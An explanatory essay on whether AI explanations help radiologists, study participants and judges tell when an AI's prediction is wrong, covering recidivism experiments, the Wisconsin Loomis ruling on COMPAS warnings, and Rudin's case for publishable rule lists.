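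Radiologists rejected about 30 per cent of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. The researchers cannot tell which, and say that fear of liability for a missed clot could also have encouraged agreement. The heatmap evidently did not persuade radiologists to accept the results at the start, and it may not have kept them vigilant later.

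Individual radiologists using the same tool also differed widely, with some rejecting half of its positive results and others almost none. Agreement was highest, at 91 per cent, among radiologists who moved the cursor over a moderate share of alerts (26 per cent on average). It was 81 per cent both among those who seldom did so (8 per cent) and among those who did so most (45 per cent). The researchers suggest that those who seldom did so bypassed the AI, while those who did so most examined its claims and rejected some. If so, some radiologists in this one hospital system behaved like Urbanside's breast radiologists and others like Dr. F, but the data show only correlations.

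Galsgaard and Buch observed two Danish hospitals in 2022 and 2023 for *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*. At one, the AI labelled suspicious areas on mammograms with short descriptions and gave each case a risk score. One radiologist, Theta, zoomed in on the marks to look for errors. Theta also called more women back when the score was in the middle range, even without seeing anything suspicious. Another, Tau, often ignored the AI because it slowed the work down. A third, Eta, began rechecking every mark after two colleagues missed a large tumour that the AI had flagged. The patient was examined in time only because those colleagues had noticed something else in the same breast.

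Radiologists can therefore interrogate AI marks on mammograms, so the images alone do not explain why those at Urbanside did not. However, the Danish tool replaced one of the two human readers in low-risk cases, which gave the remaining radiologist more reason to check its work. Theta's recalls also show that a score can change a decision without helping the radiologist find any evidence for it.

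The other Danish hospital used AI to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. The AI added arrows to the image and provided a written justification. The users were radiographers, who take X-rays but do not normally diagnose them, and the protocol required them to give the AI's result to the patient. On the first day, a senior radiographer disagreed with the AI's diagnosis of arthritis. A radiologist confirmed that the radiographer was right, and the patient went for an MRI. Afterwards Alfa, the radiographer on duty that day, began to compare the written justifications with the X-rays and to consult a colleague when a justification seemed clearly wrong.

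The text and arrows gave Alfa's radiographers something to check, but verifying the AI's results was not part of their job. Managers considered training them to do it but decided against it, partly because the tool was supposed to save staff time. Some arrows also pointed to things unrelated to arthritis, and even the radiographer who helped manage the project did not know what to do about them.

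Interviews with radiologists in Thailand suggest that flat images can be enough for checking an AI's results, provided the AI shows where to look. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists who use AI for chest X-rays every day. Several said they read the X-ray and form an opinion first, then look at the AI's heatmap and confidence score, and then return to the X-ray to examine any unexpected area. With practice, they learned which errors to expect from the AI, such as mistaking a nipple's shadow for a lesion. The chest radiologists at Urbanside worked in much the same way, but nobody watched the Thai radiologists work, and they may check less often on a busy day than they say.

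Radiologists may not welcome an AI tool even when they have a detailed scan to check its results against. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely and used AI to detect bleeding in the brain, usually on CT. Of 65 respondents, 22 said that reviewing false alarms took more time than the tool was worth, and only about one in ten said the tool made them faster. They were much more willing to trust the AI when it agreed with them than when it did not, although a second opinion is most useful when it differs from the first.

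## The same explanations tested on recidivism and on other tasks

A radiologist who doubts an AI's result can usually look at the scan again. Someone predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has nothing comparable to look at, so an explanation that helps with an X-ray may not help with a court file. Radiology and criminal justice also differ in many other ways, so they are hard to compare directly. It is easier to keep the explanations the same and change what people predict, as *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) did with lay participants.

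In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether the main trees in an area of forest were spruce or fir. An AI model advised both groups. In a pilot study, 83 per cent of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

### Four explanations of one prediction

Participants saw the model's prediction either alone or with one type of explanation. For the invented examples in this table, suppose the model predicts that a 22-year-old man with three earlier arrests, now charged with a minor offence, will reoffend.

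| Type | What a participant might see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | "For this model, earlier arrests matter most, then age, then the charge" |
| Feature contribution | "Three earlier arrests: +15. Age 22: +12. Minor charge: −6" |
| Nearest neighbours | The files of similar past defendants, and whether each reoffended |
| Counterfactual | "If he were 31, the model would predict no new offence" |

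Feature importance describes the model as a whole, so it is the same for every defendant. Nearest neighbours are an example-based explanation.

Each participant judged 32 cases. The model's confidence was high on some and low on others. For each case, the participant gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer.

Wang and Yin wanted explanations to help people understand the model, recognise when its predictions are uncertain, and develop calibrated trust, which means following the model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They tested understanding with factual questions at the end. Their terms "overtrust" and "undertrust" are close in meaning to overreliance and underreliance.

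In the forest task, many of the explanations in *Are Explanations Helpful?* met none of these goals, and no type improved calibrated trust. In the recidivism task, two of the four types improved it slightly. Feature contributions met more of the goals than the other types. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibrated trust, although many researchers think they resemble the way people explain decisions. Wang and Yin's longer article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, adds a third experiment and a more complex model, and feature contributions still did better than the other types.

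Wang and Yin conclude that explanations work better when people know something about the subject. That is plausible, but their participants only thought they knew more about reoffending. Most people have opinions about why young men commit crimes, but those opinions may not help them predict which young men will. The tasks also gave people different facts, so something other than knowledge could explain the results.

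Feature contributions may also have helped because their sum can serve as a confidence score. The invented man's contributions add up to +21, which suggests a clear prediction. Another man's might be +9 for his arrests and −8 for his age, for a total of +1, which shows that the prediction was close. A feature importance list would look the same for both men.

### Accuracy with and without an explanation

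In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested whether explanations make people's answers more accurate. They recruited 300 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half predicted reoffending from the records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that many US courts use. The other half used census records to predict whether a person's income was high or low.

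For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw an AI prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was an anchor, a short rule that determines the model's prediction whatever the other facts are. An invented example is "under 25 and more than two earlier arrests, therefore likely to reoffend". Each participant judged 50 cases after ten practice cases, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent accuracy.

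| | Reoffending | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| Prediction compared with no AI | No significant difference | More accurate |
| Explained prediction compared with no AI | No significant difference | More accurate |
| Explained prediction compared with prediction alone | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Participants who beat the AI, prediction alone | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
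| Participants who beat the AI, explained prediction | 3 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

People predicting reoffending without AI were right 63.7 per cent of the time. Copying all of the AI's answers would have raised their accuracy by only about 5.5 percentage points, so an explanation could not have helped much by making people more likely to agree with the AI. To raise accuracy further, it would have had to show them which of the AI's predictions to overrule.

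In both tasks, participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to spot errors. The explanations did not noticeably improve that ability. Fewer people beat the AI at predicting reoffending with explanations (3) than without them (10), but these numbers are small and the difference could be due to chance.

The income results show why such experiments need a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. People with explained predictions clearly did better than people without AI, and researchers comparing only those two groups would probably have credited the explanations for the improvement. Alufaisan and colleagues also make this point.

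Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had already found much the same for income predictions in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). Explanations of individual predictions improved neither trust calibration nor accuracy, and accuracy was if anything slightly lower with them. They also re-examined an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan in which explanations had helped people detect fake hotel reviews. Participants had become more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, and this improved their results because the AI was much better at the task than they were. The invented table in the opening section shows the same pattern.

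### Lists of factors and counterfactuals for pretrial defendants

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) asked 559 Mechanical Turk workers to each rate 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime before trial. Some saw only the defendant's profile, some also saw a model's risk score, and the rest saw the score with one of four explanations.

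Two of the explanations were lists of factors, computed with SHAP. One listed everything that raised or lowered the defendant's risk, in order of importance, and the other gave only the strongest factor in each direction. The other two each consisted of three counterfactuals. In one, the software could change any of the six facts the model used, such as the number of juvenile charges; in the other, only the defendant's age, his earlier convictions, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour.

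The researchers scored each rating with the formula

score = 1 − (f − o)²

where f is the predicted probability, such as 0.8 for a rating of 8, and o is 1 if the defendant reoffended and 0 if he did not. A rating of 8 scores 0.96 for a man who reoffends and 0.36 for a man who does not. To compare the groups, they calculated

gain = (S_t − S_B) / (S_R − S_B)

where S_t is the average score of the group in question, S_B is the average score of the people who saw only the profile, and S_R is the model's own. A gain of 0 means that the help made no difference, and a gain of 1 means that people did as well as the model.

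| What participants saw | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Risk score and all factors | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Risk score and strongest factors | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Risk score and counterfactuals changing any fact | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Risk score and counterfactuals changing three facts | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All five groups did better than people who saw only the profile, but no explanation improved performance significantly over the risk score alone. The model scored 0.80, higher than every group.

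With the model's help, people scored roughly as well as they would have by giving every defendant a 5. That answer scores 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, whatever the defendants go on to do. The reported gains imply that people without the model scored only about 0.71.

Even the model was not much better, because the facts in the files predict reoffending rather weakly. Given a random pair of defendants, one who reoffended and one who did not, the model gives the higher score to the one who reoffended about 68 per cent of the time. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, that is comparable to COMPAS and to the Public Safety Assessment, another instrument used in US courts.

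When the model's score was wrong, people who saw counterfactuals that could change any fact did better than people who saw the score alone. But their average over all cases was slightly lower, so they probably did worse when the model was right. They may have relied less on the model's scores in general, without being any better at spotting errors. That would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

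The same participants were also the only ones whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. Only people who saw all the factors could judge its fairness, measured by how much more often it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk than white defendants. The researchers take this as a sign that different explanations serve different purposes. This interpretation needs some caution because there were two positive results in ten tests, and chance alone would produce about 0.5 on average.

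One participant complained that the counterfactuals showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Another began to ignore them because they involved strange crimes or extreme differences in age. Such examples are unsurprising, since the software had generated the counterfactuals at random. A third participant lowered the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the model would have given a lower score. This is a sensible use of a counterfactual, because a prediction is a close call if a small change would reverse it.

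On average, participants reduced the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.15 when they saw the score alone and 0.59 when they saw counterfactuals in which any fact could change. The model did not use race, so participants could not have learned from the counterfactuals how it treated race. Some already had a view about algorithms and race, including one who assumed that any algorithm would absorb society's racism and so lowered its scores for black defendants.

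### Defendants unlike the training data

Researchers usually train a model on a random part of a dataset and test people on the rest, so the test cases resemble the training data. But a court might use an instrument on defendants who differ from those in its training data, much as a hospital might use a model developed elsewhere. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, therefore tested people both on cases that resembled the model's training data and on cases that differed from it. For example, people could judge younger defendants with the help of a model trained only on older ones. The study used two recidivism datasets and a third task, in which people guessed someone's profession from a short biography.

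On familiar cases, people with AI advice tended to do worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar defendants, they occasionally did slightly better than the AI. They also agreed with its wrong predictions less often for these defendants, which suggests that people may notice some errors that a model makes outside its training data.

This may partly be because the AI is less accurate on unfamiliar defendants, so a person who overrules it at random loses less accuracy. People also agreed with the AI less overall on unfamiliar defendants, not only when it was wrong. With the biographies, people agreed with the AI less on the familiar cases.

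Liu and colleagues also tried interactive explanations. Participants could make their own counterfactuals, instead of being given random ones, by changing a fact about the defendant, such as his age, and seeing how the prediction changed. People with this tool were more likely to find the AI's help useful when predicting reoffending, but their accuracy did not improve.

An exploratory analysis suggests why. People with interactive explanations were more likely to focus on age and race, and less likely to identify the facts that mattered most to the model. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. The researchers suspect that the tool magnified existing biases. Someone who already believes that age is decisive will probably change the age first, see the prediction shift, and take that as confirmation.

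A tool that people find useful can therefore fail to help them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found the same problem more generally in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. Neither people's opinions of an AI's help nor results on substitute tasks, such as guessing what the AI will answer, predicted how well people made real decisions with it. This matters for Wang and Yin's first goal, because someone can understand a model well and still not know when to overrule it.

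### Whether the user can check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a simple account of these disappointing results in their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the AI's answer is right, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough.

For example, if an AI classifies a maze as solvable and draws a route out, anyone can check the answer by tracing the route to see whether it crosses a wall. They do not need to know how the AI found the route. A printout of the AI's calculations would describe its reasoning far more fully but would be almost useless for checking the answer.

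A box around a suspected rib fracture works somewhat like the route through the maze. The radiologist looks inside the box to see whether the edge of the bone is broken, which gives her evidence that does not depend on the AI. This directly checks the AI's answer, though a fracture may be too faint to see and the AI may have missed another one outside the box.

A judge can check much less in an explanation like "Age 22: +12 points". She can confirm from the file that the defendant is 22, and she may know that young defendants reoffend more often on average. But in a simple points system every 22-year-old gets the same 12 points, including those who will not reoffend. The explanation looks the same whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it cannot help her tell which.

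A judge could still use an explanation to find other kinds of mistake. If it shows the wrong age for the defendant, or an arrest that belongs to his brother, she can discount the score. In the experiments by Alufaisan's and Ibrahim's teams, participants saw the same facts the model had used, so they had no such errors to find. Adding a false arrest to some of the files would have tested this benefit, which may be the most important one in court.

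A judge could also object to the model's rule. One of Ibrahim's participants noticed that the model would have given a defendant a lower score if he had more juvenile charges, and concluded that it was "off base". That is a good reason to distrust the model, although this defendant's score could still be right.

Explanations can sometimes improve decisions even when they don't help people verify the AI's prediction. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that the value of explanations depends partly on how people fall short of using information ideally. Another of Ibrahim's participants kept forgetting to consider age until the explanation mentioned it, and a reminder like that can improve a forecast that nobody can check. Fok and Weld's claim is therefore too strong if "useful" covers any benefit, but it may still hold for the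 benefit that matters most here, recognising when the AI is wrong.

The experiments mostly fit the argument. Explanations did not improve predictions of reoffending or income, which participants could not check. In a study that Alufaisan and colleagues discuss, explanations did help people judge the fat content of food from pictures, where they could see the evidence themselves. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment on picking mushrooms, showing people similar examples improved their decisions more than showing them Grad-CAM heatmaps did. The explanations seemed especially effective when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI's classification, which also fits the argument.

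Wang and Yin's results are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's account. Participants could not verify the AI's answers in either task, since they could not visit the forest or wait two years to see whether a defendant reoffended. On that account, the explanations should have been equally unhelpful in both tasks, but they helped somewhat more with predicting reoffending. Knowledge of a subject may let people judge whether the AI's reasons are plausible, which is a weaker check than verifying the answer. The improvement in calibrated trust was also slight, and understanding a model does not require verification.

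Explanations can fail even when people are able to check them. The biographies in the experiment by Liu's team contained evidence about each person's profession, but interactive explanations did not make participants more accurate. The clinicians in the Michigan trial could see that the heatmaps highlighted bones, and Urbanside's breast radiologists had the images they needed to examine the AI's marks. People also need the time and skill to check an explanation, and some reason to think checking is worthwhile.

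It is also unclear which kind of explanation makes checking easiest. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that feature-based explanations led people to accept wrong predictions, whereas examples reduced this overreliance and helped people working with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. An example is a past case with a known outcome, so it gives people evidence from outside the prediction. But physicians reading chest X-rays did better with boxes than with example images, probably because a box directed them to evidence in the patient's own image.

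Past cases are less conclusive for a defendant. If three of five similar people reoffended, a judge has some reason to put the defendant's risk near 60 per cent, but she still cannot tell whether he will reoffend. Five cases are also a very small sample, and the software chose them by its own measure of similarity.

The failures on recidivism may have a second cause besides the impossibility of checking. In the COMPAS task, the AI was only modestly better than unaided people, so there was little room for any kind of help to show an effect. Either cause would keep explanations from improving accuracy much, so these experiments cannot separate the two.

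### From online participants to professionals

Participants in Alufaisan's experiment spent a median of 18 minutes on 60 cases, or about 18 seconds each. They heard no arguments from lawyers, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. They only had to predict risk, whereas a judge has to decide what to do about it and may be able to reduce it by setting conditions for release.

Immediate feedback is another difference. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that people recruited online could match or beat COMPAS at predicting reoffending. After each prediction, participants learned whether the defendant had reoffended. When Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment without this feedback, people did worse than the algorithm, according to Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. Lin's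 team also found that algorithms did better than people when both had a longer list of risk factors. Short profiles and immediate feedback therefore make people look better, compared with algorithms, than they probably would in court.

In Alufaisan's experiments on explanations, participants also learned the right answer after every case, which may have improved the unaided group and left less for the AI to add. A judge might therefore gain more from a good score than the COMPAS results suggest, though not necessarily more from an explanation of the score.

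Portela and colleagues tested people closer to the real users. Their study used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the main risk assessment instrument in the criminal justice system of Catalonia, Spain. Participants estimated how likely people leaving prison were to return within two years for a new crime. Some participants were online workers. Others were students or practitioners of data science, criminology or social work, including some who use RisCanvi in their jobs.

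Participants made a prediction, saw the algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their prediction. They tended to move towards the estimate, and all groups became slightly more accurate with its help. The specialists were significantly more accurate than the online workers on the same task under the same conditions, so results from online workers may underestimate how well professionals predict reoffending. The study did not test explanations of individual scores, so it cannot show whether professionals would also use those better.

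It did test a simpler question of transparency, which is how to present a risk. An absolute scale gives the probability that someone will reoffend, and a relative scale ranks him against other prisoners. For example, a man with a 15 per cent chance of returning to prison might be at low risk on an absolute scale and still rank as riskier than 80 per cent of other prisoners. Someone who mistakes one scale for the other could badly misjudge him. Participants' accuracy differed between the scales.

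Portela and colleagues also review earlier research on the effects of presenting risk in different ways. Forensic clinicians preferred categories such as "low risk" to numbers, but an experimental survey found that numbers led to more accurate predictions. Professionals also disagreed about where one category ends and the next begins. In another study, people thought the risk of violence was higher when they saw it as a frequency, such as 20 people in 100, than as a percentage.

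In focus groups, professionals said they did not expect to use a fully automated system for assessing criminal risk, but they saw value in an algorithm for training staff, making assessments more consistent, and fine-tuning or double-checking their predictions in difficult cases. Urbanside's chest radiologists also used their AI tool for double-checking, but they could settle a disagreement by examining the scan. A professional who disagrees with RisCanvi can reread the prisoner's file for something she or the algorithm overlooked, but if she finds nothing, she still has to choose between two forecasts.

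## COMPAS and the written warnings required in Wisconsin

Several of the experiments in the previous section used COMPAS, a risk-scoring instrument whose developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. A judge who disagreed with a COMPAS score therefore could not find out how the software arrived at it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS at sentencing, but required a written warning about the instrument's limits to accompany every score.

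### The sentence and the score

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them when sentencing him.

Before the hearing, the judge received a presentence report (a background document on the defendant) with Loomis's COMPAS results attached. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview. It shows three risks as bars, each on a scale from 1 to 10: misconduct before trial, any new offence, and a violent offence. All three of Loomis's bars showed high risk.

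The presentence report already included a warning from the state's corrections department that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his conduct under earlier supervision and the risk assessment. Loomis received two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half.

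Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS.

### The due process claim

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation. He also had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups. Finally, he objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

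The court rejected all three arguments. In earlier cases, courts had ruled for defendants who were not allowed to see the reports used to sentence them. Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his past. The answers listed 12 earlier arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts made the score misleading. The court did not consider whether COMPAS would pass the test for scientific evidence at a trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

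Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, and the court could not establish who was right. Loomis believed that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state's lawyers believed that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with others of the same sex. The court decided that using sex made the scores more accurate either way, and that Loomis had not proved that the sentencing judge relied on his sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". She thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's offer to submit a brief.

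The court held that judges may consider a group-based score as one factor among several when sentencing an individual. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set conditions such as drug tests. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether supervision would be safe. They must also name other factors that independently support the sentence.

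These rules are hard to apply together. If a judge decides that a defendant cannot safely live under supervision, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that informs the decision about supervision also informs the decision about prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court would struggle to tell the difference, because it has only the judge's account of how much the score mattered. In Loomis's case, the appeal court accepted that the score had carried little or no weight.

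### The five warnings

Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list the limits on its use and should also give the judge five warnings.

| Warning | What a judge could do with it |
|---|---|
| The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs the facts and calculates the score | Check the listed answers, and treat the score as a conclusion without reasons |
| Scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual | Look for facts that set this defendant apart from others with the same score |
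| Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk | Be more sceptical of high scores, without knowing by how much |
| COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has finished testing it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating | Ask for local figures, or give the score less weight until they exist |
| The developer designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing | Use the score when setting conditions of supervision, but not when setting the length of a sentence |

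The last warning is the most practical, because a judge can learn from it which decisions the score suits. The warning about groups would be easier to use if it included an example given elsewhere in the court's opinion. According to the corrections department, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who knew this could check whether the defendant had ever been violent. The department also expects its own staff to disagree with about one score in ten.

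The warning about race is the hardest for a judge to act on. It doesn't include an estimate of how large the error might be, and if she discounted high scores only for black defendants, she would be considering race in sentencing, which the law forbids. Participants in the experiment by Ibrahim's team lowered the model's scores more for black defendants, but that law didn't apply to them.

All five warnings describe COMPAS in general and are the same for every defendant, so none explains Loomis's score. They may persuade a judge to trust COMPAS less, but they can't help her identify which scores are wrong. If COMPAS is right more often than not, a judge who accepts fewer of its predictions without knowing which to doubt becomes less accurate.

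The warnings are meant to help judges follow the law as well as make accurate predictions. A judge who stops using the score to lengthen sentences is following the law better, even if her predictions don't improve.

### Whether the warnings are enough

The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, and thought this would prevent due process violations. It also wanted the warnings kept up to date. For example, if researchers tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, the report could give their results instead of the current warning.

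The court cited no evidence that judges respond to warnings in this way, and Loomis's case is not encouraging. The sentencing judge had the corrections department's warning in the presentence report and still cited the score when ruling out probation. The court took the warning as a sign that the judge knew the score's limits. The judge may have been sincere in saying the score made no difference, but people can misjudge what influences them, as physicians did when they rated boxes and example images about equally useful.

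The requirement for independent factors is also weaker than it looks, because a high score can repeat what the judge already knows. The judge said the score reinforced what Loomis's record already suggested. But the 21 questions in the COMPAS report covered that same record, and Northpointe's guide for practitioners says the scores depend largely on criminal history. Without the weights, nobody in court could tell how much new information the score added.

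The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues Caroline Wang and Beau Coker argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that courts do not need secret models. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, commenting on their article, points out that judges understand the COMPAS calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin, Wang and Coker take up his point in their reply to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

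They imagine a defendant who has joined a drug treatment programme that the score does not take into account. If the judge knew how many points he had received for his age and his record, she could consider how far the programme should offset them. Because she does not know, they argue, she must either ignore the score or let it largely determine her decision. She could also make a modest adjustment, but she would have to guess its size.

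Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any risk tool they consider. That would make the warnings harder to skip and give an appeals court something to review, but the judge would still have no more information about the score.

### Telling people how accurate a prediction is

A more specific warning could include how often the instrument is right. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) reports an experiment in which lay people received this information, using cases based on real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The 103 participants came from a pool of Americans who had reported serving on a jury.

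For each of 50 defendants, participants predicted whether the defendant would commit a crime within two years, saw a computer program's prediction, and then predicted again. The researchers had built the program themselves, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A note beside every prediction said that the program was right for 68 per cent of defendants.

Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 first answers, 340 towards the program's prediction and 50 away from it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, but copying the program's predictions would have raised it to 68 per cent.

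The low accuracy figure may have discouraged participants from following the program, as Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest, but every participant saw it, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. None of the five warnings required in Wisconsin includes an accuracy rate, although the researchers write that the court requires judges to receive such information. The participants therefore knew something more definite about their program than a Wisconsin judge learns about COMPAS from the warnings.

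Even 68 per cent leaves out something a judge would want to know. The researchers' counts imply these results for the 50 defendants.

| Program's prediction | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will commit a crime | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Will not commit a crime | 22 | 12 | 65% |

(The paper's text says the program predicted a crime for 18 defendants, but 16 fits its other figures.) The program was therefore more reliable when it predicted a crime than when it did not. A judge would want the first percentage when considering jailing someone because of a prediction, and the second when considering releasing someone. With only 50 defendants, both are rough estimates.

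The researchers also conclude that predictions of no crime influenced participants more than predictions of crime. This may be partly because participants initially predicted a crime more often than the program did, in 48 per cent of cases compared with 32 per cent. Most disagreements were therefore over people the program predicted would not commit a crime. The program's predictions reduced those disagreements by 18 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for disagreements over people it predicted would commit one.

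In a second study, participants learned after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. The program performed mostly well in the first 20 cases for some groups and mostly badly for others. Neither the feedback nor the order noticeably changed how people used the predictions. Each group had only 20 participants, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. In a third study, people became more responsive to the program when they were paid to follow its advice, but not when they were paid for correct answers.

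If watching a program fail repeatedly makes so little difference, a standard paragraph in a presentence report may not make much more. People can also misread a short message, as many clinicians in the second Michigan study may have done when the AI deferred to them. But the people who watched the program fail were lay people with no defendant in front of them, and judges may take a warning from their own supreme court more seriously. A direct test would give judges the same case files, include the warnings in a random half, and compare the sentences.

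### Errors in a secret score

The Wisconsin court responded to the problem of secrecy by saying that defendants can check the facts behind their scores. Rudin and colleagues describe a case that shows why this may not be enough. The authorities denied the prisoner Glenn Rodríguez parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He noticed a mistake on his form only afterwards, and could not get the decision changed because he had no way to show that the mistake had affected the score.

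Such mistakes are probably common on long forms. COMPAS collects up to 137 items. If 1 per cent of entries were wrong and errors occurred independently, about 75 per cent of 137-item forms would contain at least one mistake, and about 40 per cent would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues therefore exaggerate somewhat when they warn that even this error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every form.

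Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, objects to the figure of 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which answered an earlier paper by other researchers, the company says that most of the items measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk assessment. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge in their reply that the score for violent offences uses at most 26 items. At the same error rate, about 23 per cent of those scores would still involve a mistake.

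Rudin and colleagues also found people in the Broward County data whose scores looked much too low. One man had 22 earlier arrests, with charges including armed robbery and violently resisting an officer, and received a 1 out of 10 for risk of violence. The researchers suspect that someone entered his record wrongly or left it out, but they can't check without the COMPAS formula.

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide prints an equation in which each additional year of age lowers the violence score by the same amount, and they understood the general score to work the same way. If so, the lowest scores at each age should form a straight line when plotted. Those scores should belong to people with no earlier record, since a record can only add to the score. In the Florida data, the lowest scores formed a curve. Before conversion to the 1–10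 scale, the lowest general scores fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, but by only 0.021 per year after 50.

Two Northpointe representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied that the guide gives a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and was never meant as a technical document. Rudin and colleagues countered that the guide contains an equation. Jackson and Mendoza's reply also weakens the Wisconsin court's reasoning, because the court had used an earlier edition of the guide to explain what the scores depend on.

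The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants even after it adjusted for age and criminal record. But it sorted people into three broad age groups, which poorly fit the curve relating age to score. Rudin and colleagues believe that race adds little to the score once age and record are properly accounted for. However, they lack much of the data that goes into COMPAS, and only the developer could confirm their reconstruction.

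### A rule list anyone can check

Rudin and colleagues want courts to use models short enough to publish in full. One program that can make them is CORELS. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) describes it as sorting defendants into "buckets" according to what similar offenders did in the past. CORELS produced this model, in which priors are earlier offences on the defendant's record.

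| If the defendant is | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A man aged 19 or 20 | New arrest |
| Aged 21 or 22, with two or three priors | New arrest |
| Any age, with more than three priors | New arrest |
| Anyone else | No new arrest |

This list would solve Rodríguez's problem. Suppose a 30-year-old man has four priors on file, but one is his brother's. Correcting the file leaves him with three, which changes the prediction to no new arrest. If a 21-year-old man has three priors on file and one is wrong, he still has two, and the prediction stays the same. Either man's lawyer could work this out during the hearing.

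The list is also easy to criticise. It predicts an arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record, but not for a woman of the same age or for an 18-year-old man. If the court had used this list, Loomis could have pointed to the line that mentions sex instead of guessing how the software used it. Rudin and colleagues print the list to show that readers can find such faults themselves, and they do not recommend using it.

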